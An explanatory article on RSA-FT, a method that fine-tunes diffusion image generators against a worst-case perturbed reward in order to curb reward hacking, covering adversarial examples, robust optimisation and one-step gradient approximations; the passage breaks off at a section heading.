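# Worst-case perturbation of generated samples against a reward model: one-step approximations and their limits

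## What does it mean to perturb a generated sample against a reward model?

Worst-case perturbation is a technique for training generative models, such as programs that draw pictures from text, using a reward model that automatically grades each output. It slightly alters each output to lower its grade, then trains the generator on that lower grade. The aim is to keep grades from rising for images that people would not like any better. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies the technique to image generators under the name RSA-FT and provides most of the experimental evidence.

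### Generators and reward models

A generator has many adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written θ. It takes a text prompt c and random noise and produces a sample x, here an image. The generators discussed here are mostly diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each of 20 or more steps until an image remains.

People can't judge every image in a training run, so developers train a second network, the reward model r, to predict their judgements. They show annotators two images for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the network until the preferred image (the winner) tends to score higher than the other (the loser). *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) used the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner's score rises relative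 to the loser's.

Developers want the true reward r*, which represents people's actual preferences, but they cannot observe it directly during training. The comparisons train r to match r* on images like those the annotators saw, but nothing in the loss makes r match r* on other images.

Three reward models recur in this literature, and each began as a network that other researchers had already trained to match images with text. ImageReward learned from trained annotators. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app whose users typed their own prompts and picked between two images. For HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors to label and check images from nine generators, plus some real photographs. (HPSv2 has a successor, *HPSv3* (2025), but Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2.) Wu and colleagues also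 tested all three on two sets of comparisons, counting how often each one picked the image that people had picked:

| Reward model | Human choices collected | Accuracy, ImageReward test set | Accuracy, HPSv2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | about 137,000 | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | about 584,000 | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | about 798,000 | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| One person predicting another | n/a | 65.3% | 78.1% |

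On ordinary generated images, these reward models predict a stranger's choice about as well as another person does. Their predictions become less reliable when training moves from sampling ordinary images to searching for the highest-scoring ones.

### Gradients, norms and adversarial examples

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is stored as a list of 786,432 numbers. The gradient of r at x, written ∇r(x), is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as the matching number in the image increases. The gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and the opposite direction lowers it fastest.

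A perturbation δ is a change added to the image, and a norm measures the size of that change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. If δ changes all 786,432 numbers in the image by 0.01, its maximum norm is 0.01 and its Euclidean norm is about 8.9, so a radius ρ means little unless the norm is specified.

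An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ no longer than ρ, that gets a different answer from a classifier although a person sees the same picture. Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a related problem, in which training pushes images towards whatever inflates the score, whether or not a viewer would see an improvement. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the link by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion so that a standard classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The animals roughly kept the shape of mice but acquired cat-like textures. The changes were visible, so these are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, and the wrong label was intended. But the training loop was the same one that developers use for preference scores.

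### Direct reward fine-tuning

A human preference has no gradient. A neural network that stands in for the preference does, as the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out, and direct reward fine-tuning takes advantage of this. On each round it draws a prompt and some noise, runs the denoising steps to get x, computes r(x), and then works backwards through the steps to find how each parameter affected the score. Then it nudges θ to raise the score. By the chain rule,

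∇θ r(x) = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇x r(x)

The reward model affects the update only through the factor on the right, ∇x r(x). If this gradient points toward changes that don't improve the image, the update moves θ toward producing those changes.

Four methods work this way and differ in which denoising steps carry the gradient:

- ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops at one randomly chosen late step, jumps to a prediction of the finished image, and sends the gradient through that step alone.
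- DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, sends it through the whole chain or, in variants that worked better, through only the last K steps.
- AlignProp, which Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, draws the number of steps at random for each update.
- DRTune, a later method from the HPSv2 group that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains a few equally spaced steps, early ones included, and blocks the gradient at the denoising network's input.

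The number of steps the gradient passes through affects memory use and stability. With HPSv2 as the reward, Clark and colleagues reached an average score of 0.347 when the gradient passed through one step and 0.303 when it passed through all fifty, where gradients tend to explode. The number of steps doesn't affect where a perturbation goes. All four methods end by generating an image and passing it to r, and δ is added to the image before r scores it, which is why Kim and Sim could add δ to each method.

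### What reward hacking looks like in images

Reward hacking is a rise in r without a matching rise in r*. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) as the first systematic categorisation of reward hacking in text-to-image models. The researchers fine-tuned the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under several rewards, with one run per reward or combination of rewards. With HPSv2, the pictures drifted towards vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour. The HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell. A reward built on an object detector produced plainer scenes with the object in the middle.

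Hong and colleagues saw structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head, under every reward they tried. They then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with obvious faults, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, although it got 83% right on its own test set. ImageReward did better, with 133 right and 7 ties.

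Janus-Pro was trained here by reinforcement learning, without the reward's gradient, but direct reward fine-tuning, which uses the gradient, shows similar symptoms. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward by five methods and asked people to compare the results. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.29 against 0.17 for the starting model, but came fourth of five in the human ranking. Images from ReFL and DRaFT were overloaded with detail and had fine-grained noise. The team's own method came first, and they reimplemented the other four, so the exact order should be treated with some caution. Even so, the gap between ReFL's score and its human ranking is hard to explain without reward hacking.

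The samples also become less varied. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first, then converged on nearly identical high-scoring images. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through every denoising step, within two epochs the generator produced the same image for every prompt.

### Why the gradient may make exploitation easier

Hong and colleagues report a hypothesis from Zhang and colleagues that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an image consists of 786,432 numbers between 0 and 1, and every entry of ∇r(x) has size 0.0001. If each number is shifted by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 0.79, to a first approximation. If each is instead shifted by 0.01 up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score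 typically changes by about 0.001. Both shifts are equally faint to the eye. A method that uses only the final score would have to find the coordinated pattern by trial and error, but a method with access to the gradient can get it in one calculation.

Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method did. Faster optimisation makes use of what the reward model gets right sooner, but it also exploits the model's mistakes sooner. Clark and colleagues see this as partly a benefit, since finding the flaws in a reward is a step towards fixing it.

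The hypothesis is still unproven. Reinforcement learning produced all the damage in the Janus-Pro runs, and *GARDO* (2025) describes falling image quality and collapsing diversity as common results of reinforcement learning on diffusion models, so hacking cannot require gradient access. Zhang and colleagues compared whole algorithms, so it is hard to attribute the difference they found to the gradient. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) traces the root cause to optimising the same reward across successive denoising steps that serve different functions. The gradient probably makes exploitation faster, but how much worse it makes the end result is unclear.

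### The ordinary objective and the robust one

Direct reward fine-tuning chooses θ to maximise the average score over prompts and noise:

maximise E[ r(x) ]

The robust version, as Kim and Sim state it for the image space, replaces each score with the lowest one nearby:

maximise E[ min r(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ]

The inner minimum is the worst-case reward of x, which Kim and Sim call the flattened reward. It cannot exceed r(x), because the search includes δ = 0. The drop from r(x) to the worst-case reward is the reward sharpness at x.

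Suppose a hypothetical image A scores 0.90, but some change within the radius lowers its score to 0.60. Image B scores 0.80, and no allowed change lowers its score below 0.78. A ranks higher under the ordinary objective, and B ranks higher under the robust one. If A's higher score comes from a fragile pattern that means nothing to a viewer, B is the better choice. But if A is the better picture and r happens to be steep around it, the robust ranking is wrong.

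The robust objective also does little to prevent the loss of variety. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved that if a generator could produce any distribution of images, it would maximise expected reward by putting all its probability on the single top-scoring image for each prompt. Their proof covers any reward function, so it also applies to the worst-case reward, with a different top-scoring image.

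The perturbation is used only during training. The RSA-FT loop generates x, computes δ with one gradient step, scores the altered image, uses the gradient of that score to update θ, and discards δ. The altered image should score lower than x if the step works, and it is never used as output. After training, the generator produces images with no perturbation and no extra computation per image.

### Perturbing the sample, and perturbing other things

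Several other techniques also add a small worst-case change, but to a different object. Write the generator as x = g(c, z; θ), with z for the noise, and the reward model as r(x, c; φ), with φ for its own parameters. A change can then go in at four places:

| What changes | Score under the change |
|---|---|
| The sample | r(g(c, z; θ) + δ, c; φ) |
| The prompt | r(g(c + δ, z; θ), c; φ) |
| The generator's parameters | r(g(c, z; θ + ε), c; φ) |
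| The reward model's parameters | r(g(c, z; θ), c; φ + ε) |

Changing the prompt (in practice, its numerical encoding) tests whether the generator handles a slightly different request. A generator can pass that test and still produce images that r scores too highly.

Changing θ is the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation, a general method for training neural networks. Kim and Sim also change θ, using a separate radius. Replacing θ with θ + ε gives only images that a slightly different generator would produce, whereas adding δ to the finished sample can give an image that no nearby generator would produce, such as the same image with faint, carefully patterned noise. The full RSA-FT method makes both changes, so its headline results do not show the effect of perturbing the sample alone.

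Changing φ tests how much the score depends on the exact reward model that training produced, which is closer to scoring the sample with a second reward model. It also differs from adversarial training of the reward model, which would permanently alter φ by training on perturbed images, whereas RSA-FT leaves φ unchanged. Kim and Sim considered adversarial training impractical for human preferences because it would need a more expressive network and a lot of labelled data.

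## Which reward-model errors can this protect against?

RSA-FT does not change the reward model r, so all of r's errors remain after training. The method can only steer the generator away from some of the images that r overrates, and only where r gives a much lower score to something very close by.

### A floor under the true reward

Suppose that somewhere within distance ρ of an image x there is another image, x′, whose score under r equals the true reward of x. The worst-case reward of x cannot be higher than the score of x′, because the search includes x′:

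min r(x + δ) ≤ r(x′) = r*(x)

The worst-case reward is then a lower bound on the true reward. If the condition holds for every image the generator makes, the average worst-case reward is a lower bound on the average true reward, so training that raises this bound raises the lowest average true reward people could be getting.

A rising floor doesn't guarantee a rising true reward. As training changes the generated image, the floor could rise from 0.3 to 0.5 while the true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The condition also has to hold for images from late in training, which tend to be the least like the ones annotators compared.

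The argument only needs some nearby image to score r*(x) or less, but the errors that qualify are easier to picture when the score is exactly r*(x). The reward model is then like a map that shows every height correctly but may place it up to ρ from its true location. The lowest height shown within ρ of a spot never exceeds the true height there.

Preference training does not ensure that a reward model's errors take this form. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Even a perfect reward model could therefore fail the condition everywhere. That failure is harmless, because the model still ranks the images correctly and subtracting the right constant restores the floor.

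Extra limbs and oversaturated colours are a bigger problem. If oversaturation changes the 786,432 numbers in an image by 0.1 on average, the Euclidean distance from the natural version is at least 89, ten times that of a faint shift of 0.01 per number. A search limited to faint changes therefore can't reach the natural colours. The score may still drop as low as r*(x) within the radius for an unrelated reason, in which case the floor holds. But if the score drops similarly near good images, their floors are just as low, and comparing floors doesn't help separate good images from bad ones. Widening the radius makes the condition easier to meet, but creates a similar problem by lowering the floor for every image.

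### A correct hill, a spike and a false hill

A one-dimensional example shows which errors the worst-case reward removes. Each output is a single number, and r is zero except for three triangular bumps, which are too far apart for a search around one to reach another. A bump of height h and half-width w falls linearly to zero at distance w from its centre, so the worst-case reward at its peak is h(1 − ρ/w) for ρ ≤ w and zero for larger ρ.

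One bump is a hill with height 1 and half-width 2, where r matches the true reward. The other two are errors in places where the true reward is zero. One is a spike with height 1.5 and half-width 0.05, and the other is a broad hill with height 1.2 and half-width 3.

| Radius ρ | Correct hill | False spike | False broad hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.200 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.200 | 1.196 |
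| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 1.192 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0 | 1.180 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a perturbation, the spike has the highest score. Its worst-case reward drops by 30 per unit of radius, while that of the correct hill drops by 0.5. The two rewards are equal when 1.5 − 30ρ = 1 − 0.5ρ, at a radius of about 0.017. Just beyond that radius, the correct hill ranks above the spike and has lost less than 1% of its height.

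The false broad hill's worst-case reward falls by only 0.4 per unit of radius, more slowly than the correct hill's. Its lead over the correct hill therefore grows from 0.2 at ρ = 0 to 0.4 at ρ = 2, where the correct hill's worst-case reward reaches zero. It stays ahead until ρ = 3, where all three bumps tie at zero. The spike has the highest worst-case reward up to a radius of about 0.010, after which the false broad hill does, and the correct hill never ranks highest.

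The floor condition leads to the same conclusion. At the peak of the spike, the true reward is zero and the search finds a score of zero once ρ reaches 0.05, so the floor holds from that small radius onwards. At the peak of the false broad hill, the floor holds only from ρ = 3, and at that radius the floor under the correct hill is also zero.

In general, a false peak that is higher than the correct one has a lower worst-case reward at some radius only if its sides are steeper. The worst-case reward penalizes steep peaks, so it helps only if a reward model's mistakes produce steeper peaks than the preferences it has learned correctly.

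### The same objective in robust optimisation

The max-min form is older than its use with reward models. In robust optimisation, an engineer knows that a design x will be built as x + δ, and looks for an x that still performs well under the worst δ. Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues relate their problem in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) to earlier work of this kind by Dimitris Bertsimas, Omid Nohadani and Kwong Meng Teo. Their algorithm, StableOpt, is for cases where the engineer has no formula for performance and can only take expensive, noisy measurements.

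StableOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every possible design, to the measurements so far. The algorithm uses these to form an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each design's performance. In each round, it scores every design by the lowest optimistic estimate within the allowed distance and picks the design with the highest score. It then takes its next measurement within that distance of the chosen design, at the point where the pessimistic estimate is lowest. At the end, it recommends the candidate with the best worst-case pessimistic estimate.

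One test of StableOpt used a two-variable polynomial that Bertsimas and his co-authors devised. Its maximum is 20.82, at (2.82, 4.0), but a move of at most 0.5 from there can lower the value to −22.34. The point with the best worst case is (−0.195, 0.284), where a move of the same size can lower the value only to −4.33. The unperturbed value there is 0.78, so choosing this point over the maximum lowers ordinary performance by about 20 points and raises the worst case by about 18. Across 100 repetitions, StableOpt clearly outperformed four alternatives, which in later rounds tended to recommend points near the ordinary maximum.

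Whether that trade is worth making depends on what δ represents. For a machined part, δ can represent the actual difference between the part and its drawing. A generated image reaches the viewer unperturbed, so in reward training δ can only stand in for the error in r. Bogunovic and colleagues also had this use in mind, giving the example of engineers who tune a robot in simulation, where the function they optimise differs from the one that matters.

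For a reward model, the max-min objective effectively treats slightly displaced copies of r as candidates for r* and scores each image by the copy that gives it the lowest reward. This helps protect against reward-model error if r* resembles one of those copies. If r* differs from r in some other way, such as by rewarding vivid colour less, the objective reduces the generator's reward without protecting against the error.

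False dips in the reward are also a risk. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs many measurements for this problem by using functions with narrow valleys, which are hard to find but make any nearby recommendation a bad one. If a reward model had a false valley like that beside a good image, the image would wrongly get a low worst-case reward.

### A worst case over nearby distributions

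There is another way to read the objective. So far the perturbation has acted on one image at a time, but moving every image also changes the distribution of outputs as a whole. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) includes a proof that, for a continuous loss, the two views give the same number. With −r as the loss, the result is:

average over x of [ min r(x + δ) ] = min over Q of [ average of r under Q ]

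Here Q ranges over every distribution obtainable by moving each sample by at most ρ, a set called an infinity-Wasserstein ball. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the same equivalence for classifiers.

Here, the limit applies to how far each sample can move. The more common form of distributional robustness, as defined in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025), limits the average cost of moving the samples. If the cost is distance, an average budget of 0.01 over 100 images allows one image to move by 1 while the other 99 stay unchanged. Under the per-sample limit, no image can move by more than 0.01. The worst-case reward therefore covers only populations in which every image is a near copy of an original, and not a population with, say,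 fewer photographs and more watercolours.

### Steepness as evidence of error

Kim and Sim base their method on the hypothesis, taken from research on classifiers, that r generalises best where it is locally flat and that sharp regions are a sign that it has departed from r*. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove part of this hypothesis in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study of language models, whose outputs are replies to a prompt.

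1. The true reward changes slowly. For some constant L, two outputs a distance d apart differ in true reward by at most L·d. (Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz.)
2. Take two outputs no more than δ apart, so that their true rewards differ by at most Lδ. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the usual training loss, a person prefers one output to another with probability σ(difference in true reward). Here that probability lies between 1 − σ(Lδ) and σ(Lδ), which is close to even if Lδ is small.
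3. Suppose r scores the two outputs more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. Then r predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output with probability above σ(K).
4. The predicted and actual probabilities differ by more than σ(K) − σ(Lδ). So r is wrong about this pair, whichever output people actually prefer.
5. The extra loss from a wrong probability is at least twice the square of the error.

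Averaging over pairs of outputs that the generator produces for the same prompt gives a lower bound on how much worse r predicts preferences than r* would:

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(S)

P(S) is the probability that a pair is steep, meaning its outputs are within δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K.

Suppose L = 1, δ = 0.1 and K = 2. People are then nearly indifferent between the two outputs in a steep pair, splitting at most 52.5 to 47.5, while r predicts at least 88 to 12. Since σ(2) − σ(0.1) is about 0.356, each steep pair adds at least 0.253 to the loss. If one pair in ten is steep, the average loss is at least 0.025 higher than that of r*. For comparison, predicting 50 to 50 for every pair gives a loss of 0.693. The bound is conservative, since an exact calculation for a steep pair gives an excess of at least 0.385.

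The first four steps apply to any two outputs, including an image and its perturbed copy. If the reward sharpness at x is greater than Lρ, then r is wrong somewhere within ρ of x. But the argument doesn't show whether the original image scores too high or the perturbed copy scores too low. The worst-case reward treats every drop as a sign that the original scored too high. The bound on average loss covers only pairs that the generator produces, and these may never include the perturbed copy.

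### What the proof assumes

A second proposition connects steep pairs to training. Ackermann and colleagues don't perturb samples. They penalise the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the generator's parameters, and a later section compares the results of that method with those of others. They therefore need to show that flatness in the parameters leads to few steep pairs among the outputs, which takes two more assumptions:

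- The generator is a Gaussian policy. Each output is a mean plus random noise Z with a fixed spread, and changing the parameters can move the mean in any direction.
- The reward model is β-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance.

Suppose that shifting every output by any amount up to D lowers the average reward by at most m. Then the reward gradient at the mean output is no larger than

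G = m/D + βD/2 + β·E[‖Z‖]

If K/δ is greater than G, a steep pair must include at least one output farther than (K/δ − G)/β from the mean, so P(S) is at most twice the probability that the noise exceeds that distance. A flatter optimum has a smaller m, which makes G smaller and steep pairs fewer.

The step from parameters to outputs has a weak point. The proposition bounds D from above but not from below, and m/D grows without limit as D shrinks. If some direction in output space barely responds to the parameters, D may be tiny and the guarantee may provide almost no protection. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that text replies aren't Gaussian, and there is no reason to expect a diffusion model's images to be Gaussian either.

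Perturbing the sample directly avoids this proposition, but it still relies on the true reward changing slowly, and how plausible that is depends on the measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues point out that distance is hard to define for text, and that in a reasoning task only one answer may deserve any reward. For images, pixel values give an obvious distance, and a change nobody can see should hardly affect what people prefer. But a small Euclidean distance doesn't guarantee an invisible change. Changing a 10 by 10 pixel patch by 0.5 gives a distance of about 8.7, slightly less than a faint shift of 0.01 across the whole image. The patch change could still ruin an eye in a small face. The true reward can therefore drop sharply at that radius, so a large drop in r might be correct. The maximum norm separates the two cases, since it is 50 times larger for the patch.

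### Errors that are flat

A high rate of steep pairs proves that r is inaccurate, but if there are none, the inequality only guarantees that the excess loss is at least zero, which is always true. For example, a reward model could add a bonus to every photorealistic picture without making any pair steep, if the bonus increased gradually with realism.

Ackermann and colleagues themselves warn that penalising the gradient could favour flat but incorrect maxima and might even cause reward hacking. They hadn't seen this happen in their experiments and didn't know of a reward with such maxima. If it did happen, a small gradient would falsely reassure a developer watching it for signs of trouble.

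Image reward models seem likely to contain such an error. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on PickScore, and separately on a new reward model built from about 5 million human votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Training on preferences alone did more harm to a second generator, Ideogram-4. With the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, its win rate against the original was 27% after training on the new reward model and 33% after training on PickScore.

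Ban and colleagues then trained FLUX.2-dev with extra rewards for following the prompt and examined 205 of the remaining failures. The recurring faults were unrequested garbled text and photorealism where the prompt specified another style. For example, one prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, but the trained generator produced something closer to a photograph.

A picture that looks like a photograph still looks like one after any faint change to its pixels. If r overrates it for its style, r probably overrates slightly changed versions too, so the worst-case reward includes most of the same excess reward. Consistent with this, Ban and colleagues added random noise and colour changes to the images when training their reward model, to make it less sensitive to low-level detail, and the generator still learned to exploit it. This evidence is inconclusive because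 random noise is a much milder test than a worst-case perturbation, and the reported results cover only win rates and failure types, not how steep the reward was around the failures.

The 202 pairs of clean and faulty images that Hong and colleagues assembled provide similar evidence. The reward built on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and a reward that used a language model to check the image against the prompt did so in 149. When a score is the same with and without the fault, its steepness carries no information about the fault. HPSv2 rarely gives both images the same score, but the difference can be small. For the prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, it gave the clean image 0.3293 and the faulty one 0.3362. The faulty image wrongly scored slightly higher, even though a viewer can easily tell the two apart.

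Correcting an error like this requires information that r doesn't contain. To detect the drift towards photorealism, Ban and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to compare each new image with the original generator's image for the same prompt. They cancelled any positive preference reward when the new image had moved too far towards photorealism.

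## How is the worst-case perturbation computed in one gradient step?

Finding the lowest score near an image by trial and error is infeasible, because even if each of the image's 786,432 numbers could only move up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2^786,432 altered images to score. Kim and Sim instead use a formula that needs only the reward gradient at the original image. Below, g is that gradient, ∇r(x), and x(θ) is the image that the generator makes with parameters θ.

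### From a slope to a step

Over a short distance, the reward model behaves roughly like a straight slope:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g·δ

The product g·δ multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. Nothing else on the right depends on δ, so the worst perturbation makes g·δ as negative as possible.

Under the Euclidean norm, g·δ can never fall below −‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value when δ points directly against g. The worst choice therefore uses the whole radius in that direction:

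δ = −ρ g/‖g‖, with a predicted drop of ρ‖g‖

Under the maximum norm, each number in the image has its own limit of ρ, so each entry of δ can be chosen separately. It should be −ρ where the gradient is positive and +ρ where it is negative:

δ = −ρ sign(g), with a predicted drop of ρ times the sum of the absolute entries of g

For an image with only two numbers, a gradient of (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1, the Euclidean step is (−0.06, −0.08), with a predicted drop in reward of 0.5. The sign step is (−0.1, −0.1), with a predicted drop of 0.7. The second drop is larger partly because the sign step is longer, with a Euclidean length of about 0.14 compared with 0.1.

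Both steps come from research on fooling classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the sign version as the fast gradient sign method, which moves an image up the gradient of the classifier's loss. In one demonstration, they changed a photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave it a different label. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the Euclidean version as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Kim and Sim use the Euclidean version, but move down the reward instead of up a loss.

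### What each norm permits in an image

To compare the two norms fairly, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest matching the radii by multiplying the per-number limit by the square root of the number of entries, so a limit of 0.01 goes with a Euclidean radius of about 8.9. The two steps can still differ a great deal at matched radii, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread:

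| Entries with a non-zero gradient | Size of each | Euclidean step: change per number | Euclidean step: predicted drop | Sign step: change per number | Sign step: predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| One in 10 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| One in 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The Euclidean step puts most of the change where the score is most sensitive, so it can visibly alter a small patch. The sign step changes each number by at most ρ, but it changes numbers that barely affect the score by the same amount as those that affect it strongly.

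Neither formula keeps the altered image within the valid range of pixel values. The usual remedy, described in University of Pennsylvania notes on adversarial examples, is to clip each value to between 0 and 1. Clipping shortens the step wherever the image is already close to pure black or white. Kim and Sim's formula is also undefined when g is exactly zero, because there is then no direction to move in.

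### One training update

With the sample perturbation alone, an update has five steps:

1. Draw a prompt and some noise, and run the generator to get x.
2. Score x and work backwards through the reward model, as far as the image, to get g.
3. Compute δ = −ρ g/‖g‖ and from then on treat it as a constant.
4. Score x + δ and work backwards through the reward model again, to get the gradient at the altered image.
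5. Pass this second gradient back through the generator and nudge θ to raise the score.

Ordinary direct reward fine-tuning would pass g itself back to θ after step 2. Here g serves only to find δ, and the update becomes

(∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r(x + δ)

Computing the perturbation adds one forward and one backward pass through the reward model. The generator still runs once in each direction. Kim and Sim use 50 denoising steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 28 with Stable Diffusion 3, so the extra passes through the reward model should add fairly little to the total computation.

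### Why the update penalises steepness

The gradient at the altered image differs from g because the slope of r changes along the way. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate of change, so to first order

∇r(x + δ) ≈ g + Hδ = g − ρ H g/‖g‖

This is also the gradient of a different objective:

r(x) − ρ‖g‖

The gradient of ‖g‖ with respect to the image is H g/‖g‖, so scoring the altered image is almost the same as scoring the original and subtracting a steepness penalty weighted by the radius ρ. For the sign step, the penalty is ρ times the sum of the absolute entries of g.

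Suppose an image again has two numbers, a and b, and r = a + 5b². At a = 0 and b = 0.1, the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training would raise both numbers equally. The slope in b increases with b, while the slope in a is constant. With ρ = 0.05, the perturbation is about (−0.035, −0.035) and the gradient at the altered image is (1, 0.65), so training raises a more than b. With ρ = 0.2, the gradient there is (1, −0.41), so training lowers b even though raising b would increase the original image's reward.

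Computing H is impractical because it has about 618 billion entries for a 512 by 512 image. The second gradient makes it possible to estimate Hδ, the only product needed, without computing H. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) use the same trick in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* to penalise the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to its parameters. They warn that too long a step makes the estimate inaccurate, while too short a step makes the two gradients nearly identical, so their difference loses precision.

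In RSA-FT, ρ sets both the length of the step and the weight of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues separate these roles by adding (1 − α) times the first gradient to α times the second, which gives a penalty weight of αρ. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the case α = 1. For one network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the test error was 18.99% with ordinary training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with α tuned separately. The same mixture would require no extra gradient computation in reward training, because step 2 already produces the first gradient.

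Without the division by ‖g‖, the step would be δ = −ρg, which is long where r is steep and short where r is nearly flat. The penalty would then be proportional to ‖g‖² instead of ‖g‖. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) draws the same distinction between two versions of SAM and describes those versions as equally effective.

### What the penalty can and can't do

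Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for small perturbations, adversarial training on equal shares of clean and perturbed images amounts to adding a penalty to the loss equal to half the radius times the size of the gradient. Training can then adjust the classifier's parameters to make the loss flatter around the training images. In RSA-FT the reward model is frozen, so the penalty can only move the generator's images to places where r is already less steep.

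The perturbation also has an effect only where the slope changes. The narrow false spike from the earlier one-dimensional example has straight sides with a slope of 30. A sample 0.02 from its centre, perturbed by ρ = 0.02, scores 0.6 lower than before, but the slope at the perturbed point is still 30, so training still pushes the sample up the spike at full strength. If the sample is 0.04 from the centre, its perturbed copy lands beyond the foot of the spike, where the slope is zero, so training does not push it towards the spike. The perturbation has therefore narrowed the region from which the spike attracts samples, from 0.05 on each side to 0.03. At ρ = 0.05 the region disappears, while the correct hill still attracts samples from 1.95 away instead of 2.

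Near the top of a rounded peak, the penalty instead adds to the upward push, because the slope gets gentler towards the top. This happens on false peaks as well as correct ones.

### Holding the perturbation fixed

Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on x. A full derivative of r(x + δ) would include another term for this dependence. Kim and Sim say they leave out the corresponding term when they perturb the generator's parameters, but their formulas don't show whether they also leave it out for δ.

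Ignoring how δ depends on x when differentiating r(x + δ) does not change the gradient to first order in ρ. The Euclidean step always has length ρ, so only its direction can change with x. Because δ points directly against g, a slight turn moves x + δ across the slope, where the score stays almost the same. The omitted term is therefore proportional to ρ², while the penalty's effect on the gradient is proportional to ρ. The omitted term is also divided by ‖g‖, so it can become important where r is nearly flat.

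In the two-number example with ρ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the second entry of the gradient from 1 to 0.65 when δ is held fixed, and to 0.71 when the full derivative is used. The two reductions are similar, and the difference between them shrinks as ρ does.

Experiments on classifiers give no reason to include the term. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SAM, dropped it to save computation. Putting it back in an initial experiment unexpectedly made performance worse. For the sign step, the term is zero or undefined everywhere, because a number's sign is constant except where it flips. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that training therefore can't anticipate how the perturbation will respond to changes in the model's parameters. They tried smoother perturbations that would allow this, but those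 improved the classifier much less.

### Danskin's theorem

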